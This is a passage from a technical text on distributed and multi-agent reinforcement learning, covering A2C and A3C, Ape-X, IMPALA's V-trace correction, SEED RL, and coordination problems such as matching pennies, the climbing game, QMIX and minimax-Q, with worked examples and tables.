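OpenAI found that A2C, its synchronous version of A3C, performed better than its asynchronous implementations. It saw no evidence that the noise from asynchronous updates helped, although researchers had wondered whether A3C worked partly because this noise added exploration or kept the network from fitting its recent data too closely. OpenAI also found A2C more cost-effective than A3C on machines with a single GPU.

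Assran and colleagues trained both methods on six Atari games, using a stronger version of A3C in which each worker runs 16 simulators. The table gives the score of the best policy from ten training runs.

| Game | A3C, 40 million steps | A2C, 25 million steps | A2C, 40 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 5,674 | 8,755 | 9,829 |
| Breakout | 414 | 419 | 495 |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Qbert | 14,923 | 16,805 | 19,928 |
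| Seaquest | 1,840 | 1,850 | 1,894 |
| Space Invaders | 2,232 | 2,846 | 3,021 |

A2C matched or beat A3C on every game with five-eighths of the experience, although the margins on Breakout and Seaquest are tiny. The best of ten runs is also a poor guide to a typical run. Yin and colleagues similarly report that a distributed version of PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy) did better with synchronous updates.

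*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists A2C as a common simple baseline and A3C as historically important but less common. The main advantage of asynchrony was that it kept 16 processor cores busy, which mattered less once GPUs could process a whole batch together.

Strict synchronisation has its own problems. Every update waits for the slowest simulator, and Assran and colleagues found that A2C runs failed more often with more simulators on all six games. The larger batches and step sizes may contribute, and the copies can also become too similar. Assran and colleagues report that Stooke and Abbeel (2018), in *Accelerated Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, partly fixed the instability by taking a random number of random actions at the start of training. This suggests that variety among the copies is what helps, and a synchronous system can have that too.

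### Designs with no central copy

Gorila, A3C and PAAC each keep one authoritative set of parameters. Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, did without one. They were training virtual robots to find their way through 3D scans of buildings, where both the simulator and the network need a GPU, and a central server would have become a bottleneck. Each GPU in their system has a complete copy of the network, gathers experience from four simulators and computes a PPO gradient. An operation called AllReduce then averages the gradients and gives every GPU the result:

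θₙ(new) = update( θₙ, (1/N) Σᵢ ∇J(θᵢ) )

The copies start out identical and always receive the same change, so they stay identical, and any of them could serve as the finished policy. The "DD" in DD-PPO stands for "decentralized distributed", but only the storage of parameters is decentralized. DD-PPO has only one decision-maker, so its control is not decentralized in the multi-agent sense.

To avoid long waits, the system stops the slower workers early once a set share of the others have finished. A threshold of 60% worked well. Large buildings, which take longer to simulate, therefore contribute less experience, but Wijmans and colleagues saw no loss in performance. They measured a speedup of 107 times on 128 GPUs and 196 times on 256. With 64 GPUs, they trained for 2.5 billion steps in under three days. The resulting policy failed on about one in a thousand validation episodes in buildings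 it had not trained in, and its routes were within 3% of the shortest possible.

GALA, a gossip-based design by Assran and colleagues, does not require the copies to be identical. Several A2C learners form a ring. Each updates its own parameters, sends them to the next learner without waiting, and averages its parameters with the last set it received. This averaging brings the copies closer together after local updates have made them differ.

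Assran and colleagues prove that the distance between the copies and their common average stays below αβ̃L/(1 − β). Here α is the learning rate, L is the largest local update, β is a number below 1 that depends on how the learners are connected, and β̃ is a constant that grows with the message delay. The proof requires that delays are bounded and that information from every learner eventually reaches all the others. In their experiments, the measured distance was close to an earlier, more detailed version of the bound. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the copies perform well, because it makes no assumption about what the local updates optimize.

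GALA has several sets of parameters, but they are close enough that treating them as one learner is a good approximation. The small differences between them seem to help. Across 600 runs with different numbers of simulators, GALA exceeded half of A2C's usual score at least as often as A2C did in every setting. Its learners' gradients were also less correlated, which fits the idea that variety among the learners stabilises training.

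### Does A3C provably converge?

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, calls convergence theory for A3C's unlocked updates an open problem. Rawat notes that existing proofs for asynchronous learning mostly concern one learner that follows a single trajectory and updates different state-action pairs at different times, rather than parallel workers that send gradients to shared parameters.

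The problem is only partly open, because Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had already proved convergence for a simplified A3C in *Towards Understanding Asynchronous Advantage Actor-critic*. If workers draw each sample independently, reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of ε^(−2.5)/N samples per worker, where N is the number of workers. Sixteen workers would therefore each need about a sixteenth as many samples as a single worker, a linear speedup. Samples from real games aren't independent, since each frame follows from the last. For such samples, Shen and colleagues prove convergence when delays are bounded, but their bound on the number of samples is of the same order as for a single worker, so the theory doesn't yet guarantee the speedup that Mnih and colleagues measured.

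Their critic is also much simpler than the one Mnih and colleagues used for Atari. It computes values as a weighted sum of fixed features and uses one-step returns, whereas the Atari critic used a neural network and returns of up to five steps. No proof covers that combination when workers write updates without locks.

More recent theory tends to analyse new algorithms instead. *Asynchronous Policy Gradient Aggregation for Efficient Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Tyurin, Spiridonov and Rudenko, 2025) proves efficiency guarantees for two methods that combine policy gradients from workers running at different speeds. One of the methods also allows the workers' environments to differ. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses language-model training in which many workers generate text with old versions of a policy. Only one learner updates the parameters, so updates can't collide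 as they can in A3C.

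## How do many actors feed one learner in Ape-X and IMPALA?

In Gorila and A3C, every worker computes gradients, which soon go out of date. In Ape-X and IMPALA, which DeepMind researchers published in 2018, hundreds of actors play and send their recorded experience to one learner, which computes the gradients. A recorded step stays accurate however much the network changes, because that action in that state did lead to that reward and that next state. But the current policy may be less likely to choose that action, and the two systems handle this in different ways.

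### Ape-X: one shared memory

Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, built Ape-X around a single replay memory. In the Atari version, every actor repeats four steps:

1. It plays its own copy of the game using a local copy of the network, and stores each step in a local buffer.
2. It gives each stored step a priority, which is the size of the gap between the network's predicted value and the target computed from what happened next.
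3. It sends the steps and their priorities to the shared memory in batches of 50.
4. Every 400 frames, or about 2.8 seconds, it copies the latest parameters from the learner.

The learner runs its own loop at the same time, without waiting for the actors:

1. It draws 512 steps from the memory, choosing high-priority steps more often.
2. It updates the network with a form of Q-learning whose target includes three steps of reward.
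3. It recalculates the priorities of the steps it has just used.
4. After every 100 updates, it deletes the oldest steps if the memory holds more than two million.

Prioritized DQN gave each new step the highest priority seen so far and corrected that priority only after sampling the step. With hundreds of actors, so many new steps would arrive that the learner would train on little else. Ape-X's actors already calculate Q values to choose their actions, so they can set sensible priorities with almost no extra computation.

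Horgan and colleagues used 360 actors, which together produced about 50,000 frames a second. Each action lasts four frames, so the actors produced about 12,500 steps a second, enough to replace the whole memory in 160 seconds. The learner made about 19 updates a second, so the oldest steps in memory came from a network about 3,000 updates out of date. It processed only 9,700 steps a second, so it used each step less than once on average.

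Q-learning can use such old data because its target is based on the best next action, whatever the actor did next. Ape-X's three-step target weakens this advantage because it includes rewards from the actor's next two actions. Horgan and colleagues did not correct for this and acknowledged that it could, in theory, distort the value estimates.

The actors also explore at different rates. Actor i, counting from 0 to N − 1, chooses a random action with probability:

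εᵢ = ε^(1 + iα/(N − 1)), with ε = 0.4 and α = 7

The first actor's exponent is 1, so it acts randomly 40% of the time. The last actor's exponent is 8, so it acts randomly about once in every 1,500 actions (0.4⁸ ≈ 0.0007). An actor halfway along the list acts randomly about 1.6% of the time. These rates stay fixed throughout training. Actors with low rates can get far into a game that one bad move would end, while those with high rates keep trying actions that the current policy avoids.

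After five days of training, Ape-X had a median score of 434% across 57 Atari games, where 100% is human performance. Rainbow, the best earlier single-GPU method in the comparison, scored 223% after ten days. When games began from positions that human players had reached, Ape-X scored 358% and Rainbow scored 153%. But Ape-X trained on 22.8 billion frames, 114 times as many as Rainbow's 200 million, and used 376 processor cores. The result showed how much a system could gain from plentiful simulated play, but not that Ape-X learned more from each frame.

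### More experience or more varied experience?

Horgan and colleagues also trained Ape-X with 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 actors for 35 hours on six games. Scores rose consistently with the number of actors, although the learner updated at the same rate. They suggest that a policy can get stuck in a mediocre strategy, and that many actors exploring to different degrees are more likely to find a better one.

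More recent data alone does not seem to explain the improvement. The memory held a million steps in every run, so 256 actors replaced its contents faster than 32 did, and the learner trained on more recent data. To test whether this explained the higher scores, Horgan and colleagues ran 32 actors and added every step to the memory eight times. The contents were then as recent as with 256 actors, but the scores were lower. Duplicating the data sometimes hurt performance.

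This control shows that the learner needed distinct experience, not just recent experience. It reveals little about the effect of the exploration rates, because the formula gives 32 actors the same range as 256. Horgan and colleagues tested the rates separately by replacing the full range with six fixed values. The full range did slightly better overall but wasn't essential. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from running many separate games at once, with different exploration rates adding a little.

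The copying experiment can't separate the variety of experience from its quantity, since 256 actors produce eight times as many distinct steps as 32. Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) held the quantity fixed in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*. They trained PPO on ten Atari games, collecting 1,024 steps per round either as 128 steps from each of 8 copies of the game or as 8 steps from each of 128 copies. Using 128 copies gave better scores and covered a wider range of states. All the copies used the same policy, so the extra variety came from chance and from the copies being at different points in the game. Segment length changed along with the number of copies, and it affects the advantage estimates.

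### IMPALA and the problem of stale experience

Like Ape-X, IMPALA separates acting from learning, but it uses an actor-critic method, which normally needs data from the current policy. In the 3D experiments in *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), each actor copies the learner's parameters, plays 100 steps, and puts the trajectory in a queue. The trajectory contains the states, actions and rewards, and the probabilities the actor gave to its possible actions. The learner takes batches of trajectories from the queue and processes them on a GPU. Unlike in A2C, no actor has to wait for a slower simulator.

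By the time the learner uses a trajectory, it may have updated its policy several times. The resulting gap between the actor's policy and the learner's is called staleness, or policy lag. Suppose the actor's policy μ went left 80% of the time in some state, and the learner's current policy π goes left only 40% of the time. The actor's data then contains twice as many left turns in that state as π would produce, so an uncorrected estimate describes the old policy.

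Importance weighting, the standard off-policy correction, weights each sample by the ratio π(a | s)/μ(a | s). Here a left turn gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and a right turn gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. This restores the right proportions on average, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. But the ratios multiply over a trajectory. Ten steps with a ratio of 3 each have a combined weight of 59,049, so one unusual trajectory could outweigh the rest of the batch. *GIPO* (2026) still describes extreme ratios as a frequent cause of unstable training.

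V-trace, the correction that Espeholt and colleagues introduced with IMPALA, limits these ratios. For each state sₜ, the learner computes a target vₜ for its value estimate:

vₜ = V(sₜ) + Σₖ γᵏ (cₜ cₜ₊₁ … cₜ₊ₖ₋₁) ρₜ₊ₖ δₜ₊ₖ

The sum runs over the n steps from sₜ onwards, with k going from 0 to n − 1. The term δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) measures how much better or worse step t turned out than the network predicted. The weights are ratios with upper limits:

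ρₜ = min(ρ̄, π(aₜ | sₜ)/μ(aₜ | sₜ)) and cₜ = min(c̄, π(aₜ | sₜ)/μ(aₜ | sₜ))

For k = 0 there are no c weights, so their product is 1. Espeholt and colleagues set both limits to 1. For ρ̄, this value worked better than 10 or 100.

Take a game with two steps and γ = 0.9, where the network gives both states a value of 2. The actor goes left, with the probabilities above, and gets no reward. It then takes an action whose probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.75, gets a reward of 3, and the game ends. The prediction errors are δ₀ = 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 and δ₁ = 3 − 2 = 1. The first ratio is 0.5. The second is 3, which V-trace cuts to 1. The target for the first state is therefore:

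v₀ = 2 + 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 2.35

Without correction, the target would be 2.7. With the full ratios, it would be 3.25, because the second step would count three times as much. V-trace raises the estimate half as far as the uncorrected method does, because the learner is now half as likely to go left.

The policy update has a similar weight, ρₜ, and moves the parameters in the direction ρₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · (rₜ + γvₜ₊₁ − V(sₜ)). In the example v₁ is 3, so the multiplier for going left is 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 3 − 2) = 0.35. It would be 0.7 if the learner did not correct for the lag.

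Lowering c̄ reduces the noise from multiplying many ratios and affects how fast the values converge, but not what they converge to. The limit ρ̄ does affect the final values. With a finite ρ̄, the network learns the value of a policy between μ and π, whose action probabilities are proportional to min(ρ̄μ, π). For the left-or-right choice, the two minimums are 0.4 and 0.2, so V-trace evaluates a policy that goes left two-thirds of the time. This bias is a deliberate tradeoff for less noise. Espeholt and colleagues prove that the values converge to this policy's values when there are few enough states to list in a table. If the actor and learner have the same policy, every weight is 1 and vₜ is the ordinary multi-step return used in A3C.

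### How much the correction helped

Espeholt and colleagues compared V-trace with simpler methods on five tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D first-person environments. "One-step" correction applies the ratio to the policy update but leaves the value estimates uncorrected. In the last two columns, half of each batch came from a memory of old trajectories, which made the data staler. The figures are average final returns for the three best of 24 settings.

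| Task | V-trace | One-step | None | V-trace, with replay | None, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water maze | 46.8 | 51.8 | 40.3 | 47.1 | 35.0 |
| Keys and doors | 32.9 | 35.9 | 29.1 | 35.8 | 21.1 |
| Laser tag | 31.3 | 25.4 | 5.0 | 34.5 | 2.8 |
| Finding goals | 229.2 | 215.8 | 94.9 | 250.8 | 85.0 |
| Collecting fruit | 43.8 | 43.7 | 16.1 | 46.9 | 11.2 |

Some correction mattered, especially in laser tag, where the uncorrected score was less than a sixth of V-trace's. When the lag was short, the full V-trace method mattered less, and one-step correction beat it on two tasks. With replay, V-trace scored highest on four of the five tasks.

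IMPALA processed up to 250,000 frames a second with 500 CPUs and one GPU, while a distributed A3C processed about 50,000 with 200 CPUs. Per CPU, IMPALA processed only about twice as many frames. Espeholt and colleagues also trained one network on 30 DeepMind Lab tasks at once. With the score on each task capped at 100% of human performance, IMPALA reached 49.4% and A3C reached 23.8%. IMPALA's settings were tuned automatically during that run and A3C's were not, but IMPALA still scored 46.5% without the tuning. IMPALA took about 10 hours to reach the level that A3C reached in seven and a half days.

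Later work found limits to importance weighting. Exact weights give the right update on average, but the update from an individual batch can still be very noisy. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (Osband, 2026) treated handwritten digit recognition as a reinforcement learning task, in which a program guesses the digit and is told only whether it was right. The actor used parameters from 1,000 updates earlier. Without correction, the error rate stayed at 90%, no better than chance. Exact importance weights reduced it to about 8%. Osband's method reached about 2% without using the actor's probabilities, by shrinking updates from failed actions that the current policy would rarely choose. This was a small controlled test, not a full distributed system.

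Another solution is to keep the lag short. The library in *Abstractions for Scaling Reinforcement Learning in JAX* has an asynchronous mode that fixes the lag at one update. In this mode, PPO reached an average return of 61.9 on a simplified Breakout, compared with 69.1 in synchronous training, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. Staleness also affects newer systems, including the robot-control models in *AcceRL* (2026) and language models, as *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

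### SEED RL: the learner chooses the actions

In IMPALA, every actor runs its own copy of the network, usually on a CPU, which is slow for large networks. Sending new parameters to the actors also takes a lot of bandwidth. *SEED RL* (Espeholt, Marinier and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a 30-megabyte network, 20-step trajectories and 100,000 observations a second. The system would have to move 148 gigabytes a second, and only 2 of those would be observations.

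SEED RL therefore keeps the network on the learner. An actor sends each observation to the learner, which runs the network on a batch of observations from many actors and returns an action to each. This reduces the actor to "a small loop around the environments". Each actor has to wait for a reply at every step, so it runs several environments to keep its processor busy.

The change also affects staleness. An IMPALA actor uses the same policy for a whole trajectory, but SEED RL's learner may update the network partway through one, so later actions can come from newer versions of the policy than earlier ones. V-trace can handle this because it computes a separate ratio for each step.

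On the same type of GPU, SEED RL processed 19,000 frames a second with 44 actor CPUs, while IMPALA processed 30,000 with 176. SEED RL's advantage came from Google's specialised TPU chips. With eight TPU cores, it was 11 times faster than IMPALA and learned as much per frame. With 64 cores, it was 80 times faster, at 2.4 million frames a second, but learned much less from each frame. At 2019 prices, a billion frames of DeepMind Lab cost $25 with SEED RL on two TPU cores and $90 with IMPALA.

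Espeholt and colleagues used SEED RL to run R2D2, a successor to Ape-X whose network has a memory. This version reached a median Atari score of 1,880% in 1.8 days, while the original R2D2 had needed five. Within two years, Ape-X's 434% was far below the record, and all these scores are now mainly of historical interest. Adding actors didn't always help. When Espeholt and colleagues roughly doubled the number of actors to 1,200, used larger batches and simplified the network's input, the final median fell to about 1,000%.

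### Why the actors are not separate agents

Each of Ape-X's 360 actors has its own exploration rate, and they copy the parameters at different times, so at any moment they may be following many different policies. They still aren't agents in a game with one another because, like A3C's threads, they influence each other only through the learner. If one actor finds a good move, the others may act differently as a result, but their environments respond to their actions as before.

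Ape-X's actors don't have a coupled goal, because a formula fixes their exploration rates before training starts and each actor's reward comes only from its own game. The most useful rate for one actor may still depend on the others' rates, since two actors that explore in the same way may add little to each other's data. This dependence resembles the coupled goal of K-Myriad's policies. If Ape-X's actors learned their own rates, with a reward for making the pooled data more useful, they would have a coupled goal. The case for calling actors agents is even weaker in SEED RL, where the actors don't choose actions.

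The actors' environments can differ. In IMPALA's 30-task experiment, different actors worked on different tasks, but they all supplied data for one network and none could affect another's task. Some of the tasks were laser tag games against several scripted bots. The bots didn't learn, so they were part of the environment, like Littman's random soccer player.

The same methods can also train agents that interact. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* used V-trace to train 120 agents, with five in each arena. When an agent's learner processes an old episode, the ratio π/μ corrects for changes in that agent's policy but not in the policies of the other four, whose old behaviour helped determine the recorded states and rewards. Those states and rewards can therefore be out of date even if the agent's own policy hasn't changed.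 This doesn't happen in Ape-X and IMPALA, where only the policy changes and the environment's rules stay the same.

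## What changes when several learners share an environment?

Agents that learn in a shared environment face difficulties that parallel copies of a single-agent task do not. The other agents' policies change as they learn, and V-trace corrects only for changes in an agent's own policy. It is also harder to tell which agent earned a team's reward, there may be several stable outcomes to choose among, and the number of joint actions multiplies with each added agent.

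### A moving target

From agent i's side, the other agents are part of the environment. If they follow the policies π₋ᵢ, the probability that agent i reaches state s′ after taking action aᵢ in state s is:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The sum is over the other agents' possible joint actions, a₋ᵢ. The rules of the environment, P, stay fixed, but Pᵢ and agent i's average reward change whenever another agent updates its policy, which is called non-stationarity. The usual guarantee that Q-learning converges assumes fixed transitions and rewards, so it doesn't apply here, as Claus and Boutilier (1998) pointed out in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) note in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that an agent also can't always tell whether a poor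 result came from chance in the environment or from a teammate's exploration.

In parallel copies of the environment, Pᵢ stays fixed whatever the other workers do. A single learner's data do shift during training, but only because the learner visits different states as its policy improves.

### Why "the optimal policy" may not exist

A Nash equilibrium can be written in terms of best responses. A best response for agent i is a policy that maximises its expected return Gᵢ against given policies of the others, and in equilibrium every agent is playing one:

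πᵢ ∈ arg max over π of Gᵢ(π, π₋ᵢ), for every agent i

An equilibrium is weaker than optimality in an MDP, because playing one's part in it can be a mistake if the others don't play theirs. There can also be several equilibria with different payoffs. Teams are a partial exception because their members share a goal, so the best joint policy is well defined. Still, one agent's part of that policy may be worthless if the others don't follow theirs.

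Claus and Boutilier tested two independent Q-learners on the matching game, with a reward of 10 for choosing the same action. Neither action was better than the other until the learners settled on one. They coordinated within about 50 plays and reached each of the two equilibria in about half of the trials.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the choices match and loses a point to player 2 otherwise. If the players choose heads with probabilities p and q, player 1's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1) and player 2's is the negative of that. The only equilibrium is p = q = ½, because if a player favours one side, the opponent can exploit that.

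Write x = p − ½ and y = q − ½ for the distances from equilibrium. Player 1's payoff is then 4xy, so its gradient is 4y, and player 2's gradient is −4x. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same time:

x′ = x + 4ηy and y′ = y − 4ηx

Squaring and adding these, the cross terms 8ηxy cancel, which leaves:

x′² + y′² = (1 + 16η²)(x² + y²)

With η = 0.1, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.16 at every update.

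| Update | p | q | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.460 | 0.0116 |
| 2 | 0.584 | 0.420 | 0.0135 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 0.386 | 0.0156 |

The players' strategies spiral outwards, and the 24th update would push p below zero without a bound. A smaller step slows the spiral, with η = 0.01 giving a factor of 1.0016, but no positive step size makes the factor less than 1.

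These gradients are exact, as if estimated from infinitely many parallel copies of the game, so more data would not make the policies converge. Each player's step would improve its own payoff if the other player's policy stayed fixed, but that policy changes too. However, Singh, Kearns and Mansour proved that with infinitely small steps in two-player, two-action games, the players' average payoffs approach those of an equilibrium even when their policies keep cycling.

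### The climbing game

Learners with a common goal can fail differently. In Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, both agents receive the payoff in the table:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both agents to choose A, but learners start by acting more or less at random. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the average reward for each action when the partner acts randomly. Agent 1 averages −6.3 from A, −7.7 from B and 3.7 from C, while agent 2 averages −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both therefore drift towards C, and the reward when both choose C is 5.

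The reward for Claus and Boutilier's Q-learners then rose part of the way to the maximum. While agent 1 played C, agent 2 learned that B gives a reward of 6. Once agent 2 played B, agent 1 learned that B gives 7. They stayed there because any change by one agent alone lowers the reward. If agent 2 mixes only A and B, A is agent 1's best choice only when agent 2 picks A more than 77% of the time, but agent 2 lowers the reward whenever it picks A while agent 1 plays B.

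Claus and Boutilier prove that such learners reach an equilibrium in these repeated team games, provided that their learning rates shrink suitably, they keep trying every action, and their exploration fades. More data therefore brings convergence here, unlike in matching pennies, but possibly to a payoff of 7 instead of 11. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) describes the same tendency to settle on outcomes that one partner's mistake can't ruin, and *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game as a hard test.

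Claus and Boutilier found that agents did little better than independent learners even when they learned the whole table. These "joint-action learners" estimate a value for every pair of actions and count how often the partner has chosen each of its own actions. To choose an action, a joint-action learner averages the table over the partner's past behaviour, and that average is roughly what an independent learner estimates.

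A more optimistic rule values each action as if the partner will respond in the best way. In the climbing game, this gives agent 1 values of 11, 7 and 6, so it picks A. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022) used this idea in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, Pareto-AC, found the best outcome in every matrix game they tried. However, optimistic learners can fail to coordinate when two outcomes tie for best. Claus and Boutilier's penalty game pays 10 at two corners of the table and a penalty at the other two. Their purely optimistic learners kept aiming for different corners, and adding beliefs about the partner fixed this. Friend-Q, an optimistic form of Q-learning, had the same problem in Christianos and colleagues' tests.

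An action's average payoff against a random partner only roughly predicts where learning ends up. With a penalty of −100, the actions that lead to the two good corners of the payoff table have very low averages, yet MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, still reached one of those corners. In the climbing game, MAPPO did not reach the best outcome.

### Who earned the reward?

When a team shares one reward, each agent's learning signal contains everyone else's successes and mistakes. Suppose ten agents each add an independent amount to the team's reward, all with the same variance. Then only a tenth of the variation in the reward comes from any one agent, and the rest is noise to that agent's learner. This is the credit assignment problem within a team, and it is why Tumer and Wolpert thought that full team rewards would not work for hundreds of agents. A worker on its own copy of Breakout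 doesn't have it, since no other worker's play enters its score. (It still has to work out which of its own earlier actions mattered, as does any reinforcement learner.)

COMA, a method from 2018, compares the value of what the team did with the average value had one agent acted differently and the others had not:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) Q(s, (a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ))

Here the sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′ᵢ. In the climbing game with random policies, if agent 1 plays C and agent 2 plays B, the reward is 6. With agent 2 playing B, the average reward over agent 1's three actions is −5.7, so agent 1's credit is 6 − (−5.7) = 11.7. With agent 1 playing C, the average over agent 2's actions is 3.7, so agent 2's credit is 2.3. Agent 1 gets more credit for the same reward because one of its other actions would have given −30, while agent 2's choice was only a little better than its average.

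Computing such values requires some estimate for joint actions, and N agents with |A| actions each have |A|ᴺ of them. Christianos and colleagues give the example of ten agents on a 20 × 20 grid, with about 10²⁶ states. If each agent has four moves, there are about a million joint actions in every state. Parallel workers also have |A|ᴺ combinations of actions, but the learner doesn't need to evaluate them because the workers' copies of the environment don't affect one another.

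### What each approach learns

Researchers deal with coupling between learners in three main ways: they ignore it, use extra information during training, or aim explicitly for an equilibrium. A central controller is the limiting case.

| Method | Who learns what | Information in training | Information when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | Each agent learns its own policy or action values | Its own observations, actions and rewards | Its own observations |
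| MADDPG | A central process trains a policy and a critic for each agent | Everyone's observations and actions, each agent's reward | Each agent's own observations |
| QMIX | A central process trains a value function for each agent and a network that combines them | Everyone's observations and actions, the full state, one team reward | Each agent's own observations |
| Minimax-Q | One player learns a value for each pair of its own and its opponent's actions | The state, both players' actions, its own reward | The state |
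| Central controller | One learner trains a policy for the whole team | Everything | Everyone's observations |

In independent learning, each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the other agents as part of the environment. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this approach, training a separate Q-network for each agent. Separate networks let each agent specialise in its role, but the resources needed grow in proportion to the number of agents, and training usually takes longer than with one shared network.

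### Training together, acting apart

Centralised training with decentralised execution works because most training happens in a simulator, where the designers can see everything. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to cooperative multi-agent learning. MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) gives each agent a critic Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N) that takes all the agents' actions as input. Each policy uses only its own agent's observations, and the designers discard the critics after training. Because each agent has its own critic and reward, the method also works when agents compete.

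A critic that takes every agent's actions as input removes only part of the non-stationarity during training, although the *Guide* holds that it resolves the problem. Given those actions, the immediate reward and next state follow fixed rules. But the value of the next state still depends on what the other agents will do there, and that keeps changing as they learn.

Lyu and colleagues found a more basic limit, which is that a perfect central critic gives the same expected policy gradient as a perfect local one. The gradient for agent 1's policy multiplies the critic's value by ∇ log π₁(a₁) and averages over agent 2's actions. Averaging the central critic's values in this way gives exactly the values that the local critic would learn. In the climbing game, both agents learned to choose C in 50 runs with each kind of critic.

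When both critics are accurate, the central critic's gradient is at least as noisy as a local critic's. In one example from Lyu and colleagues, cereal with milk earns a reward of 3, pickles with vodka earns 1 and any other breakfast earns 0. If the partner is equally likely to pick milk or vodka, a local critic values cereal at 1.5 every time, while a central critic values it at 3 or 0 depending on the drink. The central critic has an advantage earlier in training because it can learn accurate values from fewer samples. Across a wide range of benchmarks, Lyu and colleagues found no significant difference on most tasks. They also warn that a critic trained only on the true state can bias the policy when agents must first gather information, because the true state already contains that information.

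QMIX lets a team choose a joint action without comparing all of them. Each agent has a value function Qᵢ over its own actions, and a mixing network combines these into a team value, Q_tot, which the central process trains on the team's reward as in Q-learning. A constraint on the mixing network ensures that raising any Qᵢ never lowers Q_tot, so the team gets the highest Q_tot when each agent picks its own highest-valued action. For ten agents with five actions each, this means comparing 50 values instead of 9,765,625.

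Under this constraint, if Q₁ ranks action A above B, Q_tot must rank A at least as high as B for agent 1, whatever agent 2 does. In the climbing game, A scores 41 points more than B when agent 2 plays A but 37 points less when agent 2 plays B, so no QMIX network can represent both differences.

A central controller avoids this problem because it treats A and A as a single action worth 11. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, it always found the optimum. But it has to choose from the full joint action space, and it needs every agent's observations while the team is acting. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora, 2025) avoids the joint action space by using a network that combines all the players' observations and outputs a separate set of action probabilities for each player. In simulated soccer, this method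 outperformed both PPO without shared information and a method with a central critic. Where agents can communicate easily, there may be little reason to make them act independently.

### Aiming for an equilibrium

Littman's 1994 paper also proposed a learner for two-player zero-sum games, minimax-Q. It stores a value Q(s, a, o) for each of its own actions a and its opponent's actions o, and replaces Q-learning's maximum with:

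V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σₐ π(a) Q(s, a, o)

This is the best result the player can guarantee against the worst possible opponent. In matching pennies, choosing heads with probability p guarantees the smaller of 2p − 1 and 1 − 2p, which is highest at p = ½. The learner goes straight to this equilibrium, while gradient ascent spirals away from it. In Littman's soccer game, minimax policies won over a third of their completed games against challengers trained to beat them, while the ordinary Q-learner won none against such challengers. However, a minimax player is cautious and won't exploit a weak opponent.

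With more than two players, or with payoffs that aren't strictly opposed, equilibria can have different values and the agents may compute different equilibria, so much later work has stayed with two-player zero-sum games. In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of its opponent's past behaviour. Double oracle methods repeatedly add a best response to a list of policies, and counterfactual regret minimisation shifts each decision towards the actions that would have done better. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (2024) changes the players' preferences instead, and tests the idea on versions of matching pennies with heavy losses for deviating.

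Recent evidence suggests that methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and regret minimisation do no better than generic policy gradients such as PPO, even though they were meant to succeed where plain policy gradients failed. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared the approaches on five large games with hidden information, using exact calculations of exploitability, which measures how much a perfect opponent could gain. Over more than 7,000 training runs, the specialised methods failed to outperform the generic ones.

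Practical policy-gradient methods usually add an entropy bonus, like the one in A3C, which can reverse the outward spiral that plain gradient ascent produces in matching pennies. Suppose each player receives a bonus of τ times the entropy of its own choice. Near p = ½, this adds about −4τx to player 1's gradient and −4τy to player 2's, so each update multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by (1 − 4ητ)² + 16η². With η = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, that factor is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, and the players spiral inwards. In less symmetrical games, the bonus also moves the point where the players settle away from the equilibrium.

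### How well does ignoring the problem work?

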